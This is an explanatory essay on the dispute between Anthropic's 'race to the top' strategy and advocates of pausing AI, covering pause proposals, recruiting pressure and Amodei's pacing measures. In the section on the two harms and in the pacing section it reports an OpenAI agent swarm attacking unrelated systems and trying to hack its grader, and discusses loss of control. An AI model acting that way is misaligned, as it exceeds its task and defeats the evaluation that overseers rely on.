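# Anthropic's "race to the top" and the case for pausing AI

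## What are Anthropic and the advocates of a pause arguing about?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of general-purpose models that people use as chatbots, programming tools and agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Its leaders have warned for years that systems of this kind could cause a catastrophe, but they have continued to build them. They argue that a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds can push its competitors to take the same care, a theory they call the "race to the top". Advocates of a pause accept much of the warning, but they argue that if the danger is anything like what Anthropic describes, the company should stop, or at least work for a general stop, because its presence among the leading companies makes everyone go faster.

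### From OpenAI to the stock market

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously vice-president of research at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. He helped build OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure that December and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Seven former OpenAI employees, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, founded the company in 2021.

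Accounts of the split differ but are compatible. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the founders wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. The Financial Times, in a 2021 report that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, traced the break to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* also describes personal friction, including a struggle between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman for control of the language-model work, and an earlier quarrel over whether OpenAI might one day sell human-level AI to governments, which Amodei found unacceptable.

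Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News reported that the company ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit. Its prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, as Tangermann noted in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). About a hundred people protested outside its offices on the day of the listing, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026).

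### The two harms, and why someone might build anyway

Misuse, the simpler of the two harms, happens when a person asks a model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the model gives it. The developer defends against this with filters, testing, and security to stop anyone from stealing the model and removing its safeguards.

Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. It begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and becomes a catastrophe if the system is so capable that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. A mild case occurred at OpenAI in 2026. Amodei recounted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei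 worries about an equally misaligned swarm that is much more capable. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Filters do little against this second harm. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic conceded that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. It also wrote that in a pessimistic case, the right response might include halting AI progress while safety research catches up.

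One reason Anthropic builds AI despite the danger is that it is not the only company able to. If several companies and states can make powerful AI, one company's abstention does not prevent it from being built. The other reason is Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of dice. He thinks a model's likelihood of escaping control depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Given these reasons and the benefits he expects in medicine and in the relief of poverty, a person can fear both harms and still think it better to be among the builders. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

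The writer Zvi Mowshowitz states the opposite view in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026): "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." Mowshowitz allows that there could be a good enough reason to continue, but thinks the builder has to provide it.

### Frontier, lead and recursive self-improvement

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company's lead is how far its best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in time. Leads are short. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", and therefore called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model very substantial (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,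 2026).

Both sides care about the lead because it determines how long a company can pause without falling behind. A company six months ahead can, in principle, stop for nearly six months to study the model it has, while a company level with its rivals would fall behind if it stopped.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could change how fast that budget runs down. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes different degrees of it. They range from mundane jobs that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter training data, to "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. AI cannot yet do the full kind, but the partial kind is well under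 way. ABC News reported that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI.

### What people mean by a pause

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but according to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. The term is not much clearer now, and at least five proposals go by that name or a similar one.

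A unilateral pause is a halt by one company, whatever the others do. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls its supporters' position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander, who thinks the position is mistaken, describes it in *Against SURA* (2026) as the view that a safety-minded company is morally obliged to stop even if it expects the race to continue without it.

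A conditional pause depends on what rivals do, and a company can arrange one in two ways. It can promise to stop once the others stop, in which case nothing happens until somebody brings them together. Or it can stop first and start again if nobody follows. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the second version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), with the company's staff moved to alignment research and product work during the pause. Irving reasonably calls this a unilateral pause, since one company acts alone at the start. But whether the pause lasts depends on the others, so an argument against stopping forever while rivals race ahead does not apply to it.

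In a coordinated pause, companies or governments agree to stop together and have some way to check that everyone does. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a global pause would require major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that all of them could verify. The headline overstates this, since Anthropic was describing what a pause would require, not starting one. Alexander describes a smaller version, in which the leading safety-minded companies pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over the next developer lasts, and use the time for alignment research.

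A treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans, would be the broadest measure and probably the longest-lasting. Supporters of a global halt often envisage one that lasts decades. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes measures including an international body to monitor AI development, a ban on large-scale training and limits on research. Scher acknowledges that verification would be hard, since inspectors would have to tell dangerous AI work from benign work.

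Pacing is Amodei's term for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and he was explicit that it does not mean halting training. For example, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes such measures but thinks they are far too weak. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and even then slowly.

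People often argue past each other over these proposals. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China, and an opponent replies each time that America cannot stop alone. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. The dialogue is about countries, and the claim is roughly true of them, although PauseAI, one of the groups it quotes, has urged individual countries to act at once while working for a global agreement. But some people do want individual companies to pause unilaterally, and Alexander wrote *Against SURA* to argue against them.

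Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and offers three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. The first reason counts against a pause that China does not join, but much less against a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can enforce. The other two would count against a long halt of any kind.

### Who is arguing

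Amodei makes most of Anthropic's public case. The company's other prominent voice on policy is Jack Clark, another co-founder and its head of public benefit according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the strongest opponent of building advanced AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. Abecassis, of MIRI's technical governance team, says MIRI demands an immediate halt to advancing the frontier of general AI capabilities, and the team has drafted an international agreement to bring that about.

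PauseAI, a protest and campaign movement, proposed a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). A treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. Frontier companies passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now stop all their work on new frontier models. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, focuses on persuading legislators to ban superintelligence.

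METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models and examines companies' safety claims. In the dispute, it mainly supplies evidence. Amodei named it as the sort of organisation that could provide embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with employee-like access who check a company's safety practices.

Other critics want Anthropic to behave better but do not necessarily want it to halt. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the advocacy group Encode, published a list of complaints in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin objects to deals for $500 billion of computing power, the removal of unilateral commitments to slow or stop from Anthropic's safety policy, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. Anthropic could satisfy him on most of these points and continue training models. Amodei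 replied at length, conceded some mistakes, and said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the company's basic strategy.

### Three claims to test

That strategy rests on three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

For a race to the top to work, rivals have to copy good practice. Whether other companies adopted measures like Anthropic's, and kept them when they became expensive, is a matter of record.

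Anthropic's argument also requires that rivals copy it because it is at the frontier. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz prints, Amodei says that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising them is at the frontier. Elsewhere he grants that they work to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If rivals would have copied a careful company that was a year behind, or changed their practices only because a law required it, then Anthropic's position at the frontier had little effect on them.

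The gain in safety also has to outweigh the added speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because better safety practice across an industry and lost time can't be measured in the same unit. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If competition from Anthropic has shortened the time available by anything like that much, the loss is about as large as the benefit he hopes for from pacing. His answer would presumably depend on when the time was lost, since he also holds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones.

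## How is a race to the top supposed to make other companies safer?

In theory, when one company adopts a careful practice and benefits from it, its rivals have a reason to adopt it too. Amodei described this in a November 2024 interview as pushing the other players "to do the right thing by setting an example" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). The opposite is a race to the bottom, where companies compete to release products as quickly as possible without minding the risks, as Fortune (2025) paraphrased him. Amodei's line in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," reflects the theory's assumption that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does.

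### From doing research to setting an example

Anthropic's early case for its own existence was mostly about research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) does not use the phrase "race to the top". It mainly argues that safety researchers need access to the largest models, because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Also, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs to have one to prove it.

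That essay mentions other companies in only a few places. Anthropic considered three scenarios, in which making AI safe turns out to be easy, hard or impossible. If it is easy, what Anthropic does matters much less. If it is hard, Anthropic's job is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and "propagate" them. If it is impossible, the job is to collect the evidence and warn others. Anthropic also worried about its own effect on the race. It trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

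In *Anthropic*, a set of notes from April 2023, the software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive. He saw no discussion of incentives, though the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to go faster. He also saw nothing on how Anthropic would affect other labs, including whether they would take notice of any safety work it published, and why.

This complaint is nearly right. Anthropic did warn of competitive races, but it only hinted at a mechanism, suggesting in one sentence that if alignment research made models more valuable, other developers might invest more in safety. Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, who thought the plan was essentially for Anthropic's people to be the good guys and have a seat at the table. Habryka wrote that Anthropic was just one more player in an arms race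 to anyone who did not already trust the company's leaders.

Amodei's later statements answer much of this, whether or not he had these critics in mind. In the 2024 interview he said that the theory is "not about being the good guy" and that the aim is to arrange incentives so that every company can be one. That is easier to defend because it relies on rivals caring about hiring, sales and reputation, which they obviously do, rather than on Anthropic's leaders being more virtuous than anyone else's. It still requires some trust, because one company has to adopt a burdensome practice before any rival has, and Matuschak's question about incentives applies in full to that company's decision.

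### Techniques, customers, the press and the public

In his essay of November 2026, Amodei described several ways in which a careful company could change the others. The simplest is to publish a safety technique and let them use it. In constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic writes down a set of principles, the model judges which of two answers fits them better, and those judgments help to train it, so people rate fewer answers by hand. For this to make another company safer, its researchers have to read the work, decide that it is better than what they have and build it into their training, but they don't have to feel any pressure to do so. When OpenAI issued its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, Amodei called it another example of a race to the top because it had a lot in common with constitutional AI.

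Rivals are most likely to adopt a technique that also saves money or improves the product, as constitutional AI does. But they might have found such a technique without Anthropic. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the ordinary pressure to release new models already gives companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. If so, some of what looks like a race to the top is just companies adopting useful methods.

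Amodei says only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. For that to happen, customers have to want the safety practice, be able to tell which company has it, and take their business there. This is plausible for reliability, since a bank doesn't want a model that makes things up, but much less plausible for protection against a catastrophe, because the customer would be paying for a benefit that goes to everybody.

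Customers can also push companies toward weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei said Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this against the company when selling their own models. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former employee Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic decided to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store what business customers send to its models, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal among the cases in which safety policies gave way to competitive pressure.

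The press can punish a careless company by embarrassing it. Amodei said in 2024 that some companies had taken up Anthropic's research interests because they found them inspiring, and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. This works only if reporters notice and explain the differences between companies, and executives care about the coverage. Scorecards help. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, grades the main developers in its AI Safety Index.

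The last channel is public oversight. Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of its models' risks so that legislators and outside researchers know what to ask of every company. Somebody then has to turn those questions into requirements. This process is slow, and it depends on a company publishing unflattering things about its own product. But it can lead to a law, so it is the only channel that can bind a rival that doesn't care what recruits, customers or reporters think. It is also the closest to what Anthropic said in 2023 it would do if safety proved impossible.

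### Following one practice through the recruiting channel

Amodei gives the most detail about recruiting, and in the 2024 interview his example was interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model by reverse-engineering it. Put together with a talk he gave the same year, which Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, quotes, the process goes like this:

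1. Anthropic puts a co-founder, Chris Olah, and one of its early teams on interpretability. The work has no commercial use for three or four years, and the company publishes the results.
2. A researcher with offers from several companies chooses Anthropic, partly because of that work.
3. Amodei asks the researcher to go back to the companies that lost and tell them why, ideally in a written list of reasons.
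4. A rival hears the same reason from one candidate after another. After about five, Amodei said, it "gets really sick of it".
5. The rival sets up an interpretability team. Anthropic no longer stands out for having one, so it has to find some new practice to be known for.

Amodei says other companies become much more interested in a practice "almost without fail" once a few job candidates have mentioned it. He names no companies and gives no count. He is well placed to know what his recruits say but much less so to know why a rival made a decision, and he has an obvious interest in believing the method works.

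The chain could break in several places, starting with the reason the researcher gives. Mowshowitz mostly likes the practice, but worries that candidates will praise whatever Anthropic is known for to seem a good cultural fit, giving the rival a false idea of what matters to recruits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic asks candidates a blunt question about money and mission, and that some job-seekers pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Those conditions teach candidates to give the reasons interviewers want to hear.

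A rival that loses a researcher to Anthropic can also reasonably doubt that interpretability was the reason, since the researcher may have left for the money. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at Anthropic's listing price. This matters less for the early years, when nobody knew that the shares would be worth so much.

Even a rival that believes the message may make only a token response. It can hire a small interpretability team for its recruiters to mention, then give the team little computing power and ignore its findings. Or the rival may have wanted such a team anyway. According to Anthropic's 2023 essay, some of its staff had found interpretable circuits (parts of a network whose function people can understand) in vision models before the company existed. Some of that work took place at OpenAI, so an interpretability team there doesn't by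 itself show that Anthropic's recruits had any effect.

### Why it helps to be ahead, and what it costs

Amodei says that the leading company can "pull others upward with more force". Leading helps with recruiting because many of the best researchers want to work on the best models. The leader therefore wins more of the candidates that several companies want, and each hire is another signal to a rival. Competitors can also dismiss a careful company that is a year behind by saying that its caution slowed it down, which is harder to do if it leads. Being in the lead matters much less for spreading published techniques, since anyone can read a paper from the company in fourth place, though that company needs models large enough to test its ideas on.

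Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also pull other companies toward safer practices when it is behind, and Anthropic has not always conceded even that much. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reprints, includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that this was among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

His own examples support the footnote. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he cited interpretability, constitutional AI and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules on what safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic started all three before it had released a model better than OpenAI's best, so any rivals that copied them early on were copying a company that was behind. Some people at Anthropic seem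 to have preferred not to lead. In a 2023 forum discussion of the Anthropic essay, a commenter said an employee had told them the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race.

Amodei calls this trade-off between influence and speed a real tension, and says the company has handled it imperfectly for six years. Whether Anthropic should try to lead depends on how much influence it would lose by dropping back, which nobody has measured. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence and speeds up AI development less, Anthropic should stop trying to lead. But leading might be justified despite the added speed if most of that influence would disappear, as Amodei's account of the frontier suggests.

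In a "race to the top", a company tries to set an example that pushes its rivals to change. Amodei explicitly says he does not mean a sprint to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Giving safety methods away is central to setting an example, because the rivals stay in the race and need to become safer. A company rushing to be first would want to keep any useful method from its rivals, and their safety practices would matter little once it had won.

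Anthropic's publication of its safety research fits what Amodei says. But he does argue for arriving before authoritarian states, and Zarkesh describes a similar attitude in the company toward other American labs. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents in safety and transparency, but says it justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of anyone else who might lead. Thinking well of OpenAI makes it harder for Anthropic's staff to justify their own speed, which gives them a motive to think badly of it. Anthropic's reason for being in front also weakens as the race to the top succeeds.

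### What pressure can't do

Recruits, customers and reporters can see that a company has a safety policy or an interpretability team, but they can't easily see whether it would hold back a profitable model for months because of a worrying test result. They can only respond to what they see, so rivals will probably first copy the visible practices that are easy to adopt, and may stop there.

A rival may also copy a document's form without much of its substance. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticises Meta's safety policy on these grounds. Under that policy, a model crosses a danger threshold only if it provides all the capabilities needed to carry out a threat, so a model that helped with one important step would not trigger certain safeguards. Companies also check their own compliance, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety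 commitments* points out. Even a weak policy has some use, because employees and reporters can quote it back at the company. But a recruit who asks only whether a company has a policy won't find out how strong it is.

Anthropic's best reply is that the example it sets includes sacrifices. Constantin reports that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei said that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will, at least sometimes, give up an advantage to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that a rival will, and the theory depends on rivals doing so too.

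Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepts that competition produces some improvements, but he objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". For misuse, the least careful company matters more than the average one. If four companies refuse to help with a biological weapon and a fifth with an equally capable model is willing to help, the malicious user goes to the fifth. Adler also thinks the race to the top is slow, noting that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. He wants regulation to set minimum safety standards.

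Amodei would probably agree with most of this. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and the race to the top a way to counteract it, and much of his November essay proposes legislation. Adler says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that setting an example is enough.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a problem that is harder to fix with a law of that kind. Mowshowitz argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He says that Amodei admits this. Amodei's own wording about accelerating the field is weaker, but the argument does not depend on it. Whether the trade is good depends on how safe "the top" is. Mowshowitz thinks it is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an industry that copied Anthropic perfectly would still be heading for disaster,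 and would get there sooner. He adds that the trade looks even worse if a company can race to the top from second place, as Amodei grants.

Amodei answers that Anthropic's record validates the strategy and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The record is some evidence that the company is sincere, but Mowshowitz mainly doubts that its methods will work on much more capable systems, and he could be right even if rivals copied all of Anthropic's practices.

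### What one would expect to see

It is easier to check whether rivals are responding to Anthropic at all. If they are, they should adopt its practices after it does and without other pressure to do so. The order of events isn't enough evidence on its own. Safety frameworks, for example, began to appear in September 2023, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. A framework published after that date could be a response to Anthropic, the Seoul promise, or something else.

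If recruiting is as strong a force as Amodei describes, the companies that compete with Anthropic for the same researchers should copy it soonest and most thoroughly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives this some support, since it ranks OpenAI and Google DeepMind closest behind Anthropic. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from fourth to seventh. Any influence Anthropic has had therefore seems uneven, although rankings are weak evidence about absolute standards, because a company can move up when another moves down.

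If the race to the top works, rivals should also copy some practices that are expensive or slow them down, such as holding back a finished model, and keep them even when the expense or delay grows. If they copy only documents and job titles, the pressure is affecting only how safe they look. And if Anthropic's lead matters as much as Amodei says, rivals should copy more when Anthropic is ahead than when it is behind.

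Finally, the pressure should work on Anthropic too. Amodei said in 2025 that other companies sometimes "do something great and we follow them". This can now be checked. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with outside testers in more varied ways. Zarkesh reports that OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text, without any assurance that others would do the same. Frontier companies normally guard these figures closely. If the theory is right, Anthropic should come under pressure to publish its own, and some of the researchers who turn down its job offers should be giving the missing figures as a reason.

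## Why do Anthropic's leaders reject a pause while asking for a slower pace?

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still opposes one, but in 2026 he began asking the whole industry to slow down, and then slowed his own company slightly. These positions are consistent if a year or two of extra time would provide most of the benefit, and if companies can gain that time without stopping. Many pause advocates think making superintelligence safe would take much longer.

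### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, with governments stepping in if the companies didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that labs followed them, but the companies did not pause.

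Some people who thought AI was dangerous also disliked the letter. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, worried that chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause, so many more people could train powerful systems when it ended. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, and they at least knew each other.

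On the Logan Bartlett Podcast on October 6, 2023, Amodei presented the RSP as a middle course between two extremes. Some people wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible. Others were frightened of it, and "the most extreme version" of their view was that everyone should stop building it, either indefinitely or for a set time. Amodei had some sympathy with the second group, but he said that stopping "doesn't make much sense to me either".

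Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe objected to this in an essay. They wrote that Amodei had used the RSP to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. That is a fair paraphrase, though it leaves out his sympathy and that he called the opposite view extreme as well. They complained that, as a result, when they argued for a stop, people told them there was evidently an acceptable way to keep scaling up AI, so nobody needed to stop.

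They also accused many people in AI safety of lying by publicly praising scaling policies while privately wanting a stop. One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if only $15 can pass. Neither the accusation nor the defence fits Amodei very well, since he seems to think a pause is both unattainable and a bad idea. The complaint about framing is stronger, because the letter had asked for a six-month pause and some auditors, and he put that at the same end of the spectrum as stopping forever.

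By 2025 he was putting more weight on feasibility. He said in an interview that year that a pause was "just not possible", partly because America's adversaries would carry on and partly because proposing even a slight slowdown would set "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him.

### An option to pause

On June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement. Most of it is evidence that Claude was doing more and more of the company's work. By May, Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark conceded that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

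The evidence on research judgement was weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But when Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark concluded that AI could not yet build its own successor, but might do so before most institutions were ready.

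They wrote that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A coordinated pause would require labs in several countries to stop together and check on one another. Favaro and Clark pointed out that the labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could end up in the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War arms agreement, as evidence that countries can verify compliance, but added that such verification systems took decades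 to build. One lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

Irving points out that to keep a promise of this kind, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do. A company that pauses first can at least define the pause to suit its own teams. Anthropic's "we would if they would" may therefore commit it to less than it appears to.

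Many reports did not distinguish between wanting the option to pause and wanting a pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also treated the post as a call on the major labs to slow down or stop. Scientific American more accurately reported Anthropic's view that the companies should be ready to slow down.

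The following week, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected the headlines and accused Anthropic of making no concrete commitments and of being vague on purpose, so that worried people and investors could both hear what they wanted. It cited, among other evidence, Clark's interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper. When Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, ControlAI quoted Clark as answering that Anthropic had built powerful technology and would keep building it. ControlAI also said that Clark sidestepped loss of control when Cooper asked about the dangers.

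Readers compared these quotations with the full interview and found that ControlAI had cut both off too early. In his answer about slowing down, Clark went on to make a comparison to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal. He said that people might want the option of taking their foot off the gas and using existing advances. He began his answer about the dangers with whether people could trust these systems, but ended by asking how anyone would "maintain control over fleets of scientists" larger and faster than any before. The readers also pointed out that the post contained a small commitment by Anthropic to organise discussions about recursive self-improvement and publish the results.

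ControlAI was right about the main point, since asking for a brake pedal is different from braking. Its charge of evasion is much weaker when Clark's answers are read in full. ControlAI also left out context from Amodei's 2023 remark. It wrote that he had called pausing "the opposite" of Anthropic's policy, but on the podcast he was contrasting people who want to stop with people who want to go as fast as possible.

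One reader explained why the two sides interpret the same words differently. A mere option to pause sounds like hedging to people who expect the current path to end in extinction, while people who expect AI to go well with proper precautions can see the option as one of those precautions and a pause today as a very harmful mistake.

### Pacing

Later in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The hobbits have to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. If institutions are too slow for AI, one can try to speed them up or slow AI down, and by September Amodei wanted to do both.

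Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days earlier and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Musk responded to the essay with "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down.

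Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the rogue swarm at OpenAI, whose targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei was disturbed by the agents' devotion to the group, for which some of them sacrificed themselves. He feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, but the incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, and the only further assumption in the forecast is that they will become more capable.

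His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
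3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only step Anthropic took alone therefore doesn't slow anything down. Evaluators can report publicly whether a company is keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development, but in September no such limit existed.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei went further in Part 2, on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided they needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than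 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

The essay also announced a trial of the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. As one of five principles for legislation, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that, on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

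Lifland has tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress still happens. If the company keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research comes about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though Lifland stresses that these last estimates are very uncertain.

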